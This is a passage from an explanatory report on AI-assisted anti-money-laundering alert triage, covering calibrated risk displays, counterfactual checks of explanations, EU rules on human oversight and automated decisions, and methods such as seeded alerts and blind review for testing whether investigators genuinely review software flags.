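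Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display for security alerts that combines a calibrated probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation based on the costs of mistakes. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the system recommends escalation when the probability of an attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. They compared this with escalating at 50%, using two standard classifiers and a public set of network data:

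| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, proposed rule | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, escalate at 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, proposed rule | 77 | 18,007 |

These results come only from simulation. Each "interface" was a formula that made the decision, so the simulation assumed that analysts would always follow the display. The paper includes a plan to test 40 people but no results. The uncertainty label could not have contributed to the improvement, because it forces escalation when the probability is between 45% and 55%, and the 9% rule already escalates all of those alerts.

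Missed attacks fell largely because the rule required much less evidence for escalation, and false alarms rose by half or more. That trade-off may be right for computer security, but a bank that weighted the two errors the same way would escalate more honest customers. In the example queue of 1,000 alerts, an investigator with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0 escalated 20 real cases and 38 honest customers. If she used the best threshold for treating a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, she would escalate about 31 real cases and 113 honest customers.

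The recommendation for the phone-repair shop would depend on how much worse a missed case is assumed to be than a needless escalation. If the 14% were the true probability of laundering, the display would recommend escalation when a missed case is assumed to be ten times as bad, but not when it is assumed to be five times as bad, because the cut-off would then be 17%. An investigator who saw only the recommendation would not know that it depended on someone else's judgement of how bad each error is.

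In the fact-checking experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47% when it displayed low certainty. Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, so participants followed a signal that was useless in this task. This is a good reason to calibrate any certainty that a bank displays. Explaining the certainty in words did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong verdicts, and some participants found these explanations confusing.

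### Counterfactual checks

A list of reasons may omit the facts that produced the verdict, especially if a language model wrote the list. A counterfactual check can test for this by removing or changing a fact and running the software again. If the explanation presented a fact as decisive but the verdict stays the same without it, the investigator should distrust the explanation.

The smaller model of the phone-repair case, which uses only the deposits and the quick transfers, shows how this would work. Suppose the software recommends escalation above a score of 50. The score is 63 with both facts, 45 without the transfers, and 28 without the deposits, so the screen could show that the recommendation depends on both facts. SHAP doesn't show this dependence directly. It assigns 29 points to the deposits, but removing them lowers the score by 35.

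Torres and colleagues use two versions of the check. One looks for a small, realistic change to the alert that would reverse the recommendation, such as removing the link to a risky recipient. The other deletes a record that the language model cited and tests whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning. The system must also list contradictory and missing evidence separately, as in a two-sided explanation.

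| Result on synthetic alerts | Model alone | With records to cite | With records and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Responded properly when a key record disappeared | 39% | 57% | 76% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from giving the model records to cite. The checks mainly improved how well its explanations matched its decisions. Some of that improvement is expected, because the system accepts a counterfactual only if the model's revised reasons fit the changed facts, which is close to what the last row measures. Even with the checks, the model failed the test in the last row about one time in four.

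This benchmark tests models on artificial data, in which the data's creators or a simulator labelled certain alerts "suspicious". It can't show whether investigators would escalate fewer honest customers. Each check also requires more runs of the language model. Torres and colleagues suggest saving the full process for high-risk or ambiguous alerts and limiting each alert to one or two counterfactuals. They also recommend restricting access, since a list of changes that would reverse the verdict could help a launderer avoid detection.

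The check, like the explanation it tests, adds no evidence about where the phone-repair owner's cash came from. A more useful check would test what happens if matching sales records are added. The software can run that check only if it has a way to use such records, and the original scoring model doesn't.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026) tested a simpler version of the check outside banking. In the study, 25 professionals and 25 students used an AI adviser for careers, investments and travel. The screen ranked the sources behind each recommendation, and participants could exclude a source and run the recommendation again. They then answered a single question, with a thumbs up or down, about whether the ranking had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. A participant who trusted a bad recommendation more after using the feature would have counted as a success.

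## Legal duties and tests of human review

A bank could adopt all of these designs and still have investigators who approve whatever the software flags. European law addresses this risk in the AI Act, data protection law and new rules on money laundering. All three rest on the assumption that a person does more than approve the output, but none sets out how a bank could check whether its investigators do, so the bank needs its own tests.

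### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the human oversight duty. The provider, usually the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the output.

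Awareness is a modest requirement. The students in Brenner and colleagues' study knew that they had read only one side, but it still swayed them. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning meets this part of the duty, although a supervisor could reply that the oversight as a whole has to be effective.

Article 14 doesn't mention confirmation bias, so its warning doesn't obviously cover an investigator who opens the phone-repair owner's file but collects only evidence that supports the score.

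Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police or border work. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent review, and it doesn't apply to alerts about transactions.

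### Which investigations count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page, lists the high-risk uses. They include software that police use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. They also include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, except where the purpose is to detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the fraud exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering software. Such software usually doesn't need the exception, because it isn't high-risk unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The Commission gives further examples on its *Law Enforcement* and *Essential Services* pages.

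| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Police software that profiles people to identify suspects | Yes |
| Police software that detects suspicious patterns of transactions | No, unless it assesses personal characteristics |
| Police software that links crimes to each other | No |
| Public authority software that flags benefit claims for a human fraud check | Yes |
| Bank software that flags possible money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
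| Bank software that detects forged documents in loan applications | No |

The classification therefore depends on who uses the software and for what, and only loosely on how much harm a mistaken flag can do. Article 14 protects a person whose benefit claim looks fraudulent. It would not protect the phone-repair owner if she banked in the EU, even though she could lose her account. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the financial intelligence units that receive banks' reports would not have to comply either when they analyse information as an administrative task.

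A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a human will make the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, but it can help show that the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt it. Software that profiles people doesn't qualify for this exemption. The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

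The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces the amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems that would otherwise have applied from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to the investigative uses in the table. The amended Act also requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

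### When following a score becomes an automated decision

Bank customers have broader protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

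The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far this right extends in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this, nobody might have been responsible for an automated decision, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the lender could have said that its staff had.

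As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or significant effects. The dispute was mainly about whether a score is a decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court held that it is when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to begin, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the crucial finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering lenders whose staff took part in the decision but nearly always followed the score.

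Suppose a European bank closes a customer's account whenever the risk score is above 80 and an investigator approves, and investigators approve 97% of the time. Losing an account is a serious matter for a small shopkeeper. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself could count as the decision, and Article 22 would still apply despite the investigator's approval. That reasoning fits most clearly if an outside vendor calculates the score. If the bank calculates it, a court might reach the same result more simply by finding that the investigator contributed nothing to the decision.

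The argument is weaker for an ordinary escalation, which only leads to another review and so probably doesn't affect the customer significantly unless later reviewers also follow the score. Investigators also seem to close most alerts at first review, so a flag alone is far from decisive. A bank has more reason to worry about its highest scores.

A high approval rate can also result from careful review. If 97% of the alerts with scores above 80 were real, a careful investigator would approve nearly all of them. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle whether her decisions would count as automated. An investigator could also have a much lower approval rate without reviewing anything, by approving half the alerts and closing the rest unread.

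### Rules on automated decisions against money laundering

Regulation 2024/1624 of the European Union (2024), which applies from July 2027, allows banks to adopt decisions resulting from automated processes or AI, under conditions set out in Article 76. The software may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks. There must be meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse a one-off transaction or change how closely the bank checks the customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report to the authorities.

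A bank whose investigators simply approve flags would therefore struggle to defend closing the phone-repair owner's account. Escalating her alert might count as a change in how closely the bank checks her, though that is less certain. Filing a report isn't on the list of decisions that need human intervention, so she could challenge the closure of her account but not any report filed before it.

The UK applies a slightly different test. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This test focuses on what the person contributed, whereas SCHUFA focuses on how strongly the outcome depends on the score. An investigator who made careful inquiries and then agreed with 97% of the flags should pass the British test, but her position under SCHUFA is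 less clear. Under either test, the bank would need more evidence of what she does than a log of her approvals.

### How much explanation each person needs

Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, proposed that banks match explanations to the people who receive them. The three worked at the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, and published their proposal as a discussion document, so it isn't binding. They defined four levels and suggested who needs each one when software produces alerts for freezing a customer's assets:

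| Level | Question | Who needs it for these alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, and what is it for? | The person who analyses the alert |
| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Internal control |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work, judging by methods that analyse the model? | The auditor |
| 4. Replication | How can we prove that it works correctly? | Nobody in this example |

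Under this scheme, the person who reviews the alert gets the least explanation. A bank could reserve the SHAP contributions for its controllers and auditors and give the investigator only a general description of the software.

However, Dupont and colleagues chose level 1 because they assumed the algorithm doesn't change how the analyst works. That assumption fails once the phone-repair screen shows a score and six contributions, because the investigator will start from them. Elsewhere, they argue that a person must understand the main reason for a result to overrule it, which suggests level 2. They also warn that staff may follow the algorithm even when it is wrong because contradicting it could make them liable, and a better explanation doesn't remove that incentive.

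### Seeded alerts with known answers

A seeded alert is a case with a known answer that an organisation puts into the ordinary queue without telling the investigator. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

The phone-repair case would make a good seed because the listed facts are all true and the records that clear the owner are available to anyone who asks. A simpler seed, listing a deposit that isn't in the account, would catch an investigator who never opens the file. The phone-repair case would also catch one who opens it, confirms every listed fact and looks no further. Someone has to intercept the seeds after the first decision so that the bank doesn't file a report or contact a real customer.

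Suppose investigators escalate 4% of innocent alerts when they see no explanation, and the bank wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 8%. It shows the explanation on a random half of the innocent seeds. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). These choices correspond to 1.960 and 0.842 on the standard bell curve. The number of alerts in each group is then

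n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)²

which comes to 7.85 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550. Another common version of the formula gives 553. The bank would need about 1,100 innocent seeds in total, and should expect 22 needless escalations in one group and 44 in the other. The number grows quickly if the rise is smaller:

| Needless escalation rises from 4% to | Innocent alerts per group |
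|---|---|
| 12% | 177 |
| 8% | 550 |
| 6% | 1,861 |
| 5% | 6,743 |

A team of 20 investigators who each review 40 alerts a day handles 800 alerts daily. If one alert in 50 were an innocent seed, the team would need about 14 weeks to review 1,100 seeds. A bank that stopped at 100 seeds per group would have only about one chance in five of detecting the rise to 8%, so failing to detect it would be weak evidence that no rise had occurred.

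The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which is roughly right if the bank randomises alert by alert. If the bank instead gives the explanation to some investigators and not to others, the calculation greatly underestimates the sample needed, because one person's decisions resemble each other. With 55 seeds per investigator and a correlation of only 0.05 between decisions by the same person, the bank would need about 2,000 alerts per group, and 37 investigators in each group instead of 10.

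The bank also needs seeded cases that involve actual laundering, because otherwise an investigator who closed every case would get a perfect result. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of laundering cases that investigators escalate takes about 350 such cases per group. The experiment at the online merchant had about 75 frauds in each condition.

Staff may learn to recognise the seeds, for example because an invented customer has no activity after the alert or the same unusual surname comes up twice. The results then show how investigators behave when they know they are being watched. The bank can check for this by comparing how long investigators spend on seeds and on ordinary alerts, or by occasionally asking them to guess which cases were tests. Investigators who know only that seeds exist may review every alert more carefully, which is good for customers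 but means the test measures review at its best.

### Hiding the score or the explanation at random

The bank can also run an experiment by randomly splitting its ordinary alerts into three equal groups. Investigators would see both the score and the explanation in one group, only the score in another, and neither in the third. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the explanation, which Bono's phishing trial could not do.

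This test needs no invented cases, so a large sample is easy to collect. Detecting a difference between escalation rates of 7% and 10% takes about 1,350 alerts in each group, or roughly five working days for the same team.

Comparing decisions made with and without the explanation can only show whether the screen changes them. If investigators escalate 10% of alerts with the explanation and 7% without it, the extra three alerts in every hundred could all involve money laundering, or none of them could. The case team could help by judging the escalated alerts without knowing which screen the investigator saw, although its judgement could also be wrong. The order of the queue may also reveal a hidden score, and an unusually empty screen may make investigators more careful than usual.

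### Placebo explanations

A bank could adapt Amarasinghe and colleagues' placebos for seeded alerts by showing investigators a list of only those facts that seem suspicious but are unrelated to laundering. If investigators escalated innocent seeded alerts as often with this list as with a real one, and less often with no list, the mere presence of reasons would be pushing them towards escalation.

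A bank should never run a placebo test on a real customer's case, because an investigator could copy the false reasons into the case file. Placebo tests also stop working sooner than other tests, because an investigator who notices one absurd list of reasons will probably warn colleagues. She may also start to distrust real explanations that would have helped her. An investigator who ignores every list would pass the test, even if she escalates on the score alone.

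### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another investigator decides each alert in a random sample without seeing the score, the explanation or the first decision. The sample should include closed alerts, because the security analysts in Bono's trial relied too much on the software mainly when it classified a threat as harmless.

It is essential that the second investigator not know the first one's decision. Suppose each would wrongly escalate 20% of honest customers. Both will wrongly escalate about 4% of these customers if they judge independently, but about 20% if the second simply follows the first, in which case the second signature on the file does nothing to reduce errors.

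Dupont and colleagues describe a related arrangement at a French financial institution, where software had partly replaced the staff who did the first check. This made it harder to know what the software was missing, so the institution assigned some of those staff to label cases by hand alongside the algorithm. The labels were mainly meant for monitoring and retraining the model, but a bank could use similar labels to check its investigators.

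A disagreement doesn't reveal who was right. If the blind reviewer closes the phone-repair alert that the first investigator escalated, she may have asked for the sales records or been in a hurry. Two investigators can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they trained together. The 4% figure is correct only if their errors are independent. With real customers they aren't, because an honest customer with odd-looking transactions tends to mislead everyone.

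### Tracking threshold and discrimination

A bank can apply the signal detection formulas to the results from real and innocent seeds to track each team's evidence threshold and how well it tells real cases from innocent ones. The bank can then distinguish a team that has lowered its standard of evidence from one that escalates cases without reading them.

Small samples make these figures unreliable. If a team receives 20 real and 100 innocent seeds in a quarter and escalates 40% of the real ones and 4% of the innocent ones, its estimated d′ is 1.5, plus or minus about 0.7. The true value could be 0.8, the same as in the earlier example of an investigator who escalates one alert in five unread. With 100 real and 550 innocent seeds, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.3. Most banks would have to combine several quarters to get that many, and by then the team's members or software may have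 changed.

Teams need the same mix of seeded cases, or the team with harder ones will look less skilled. If managers punish only needless escalations, investigators will protect themselves by closing more alerts, and the figures will improve while launderers get through. An EU bank that used AI to evaluate its investigators' performance would also be using a system on the high-risk list.

### Cases whose truth nobody learns

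All the tests that need correct answers use cases that somebody has already solved. The launderers in the seeded cases are people who were caught, or fictional ones based on them, so a team could score well on familiar schemes and still miss a new one. The innocent seeded cases have a similar problem, because a bank can most easily prove the innocence of customers who keep good records, while the honest customers most at risk of a needless escalation may be those who can't produce any.

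A bank can follow a random sample of closed and escalated alerts for several years and record later prosecutions, police requests and customer complaints. Most launderers will never appear in these records because nobody discovers them. Police may also ask about a customer only because the bank reported her, and then their interest doesn't confirm that the investigator was right.
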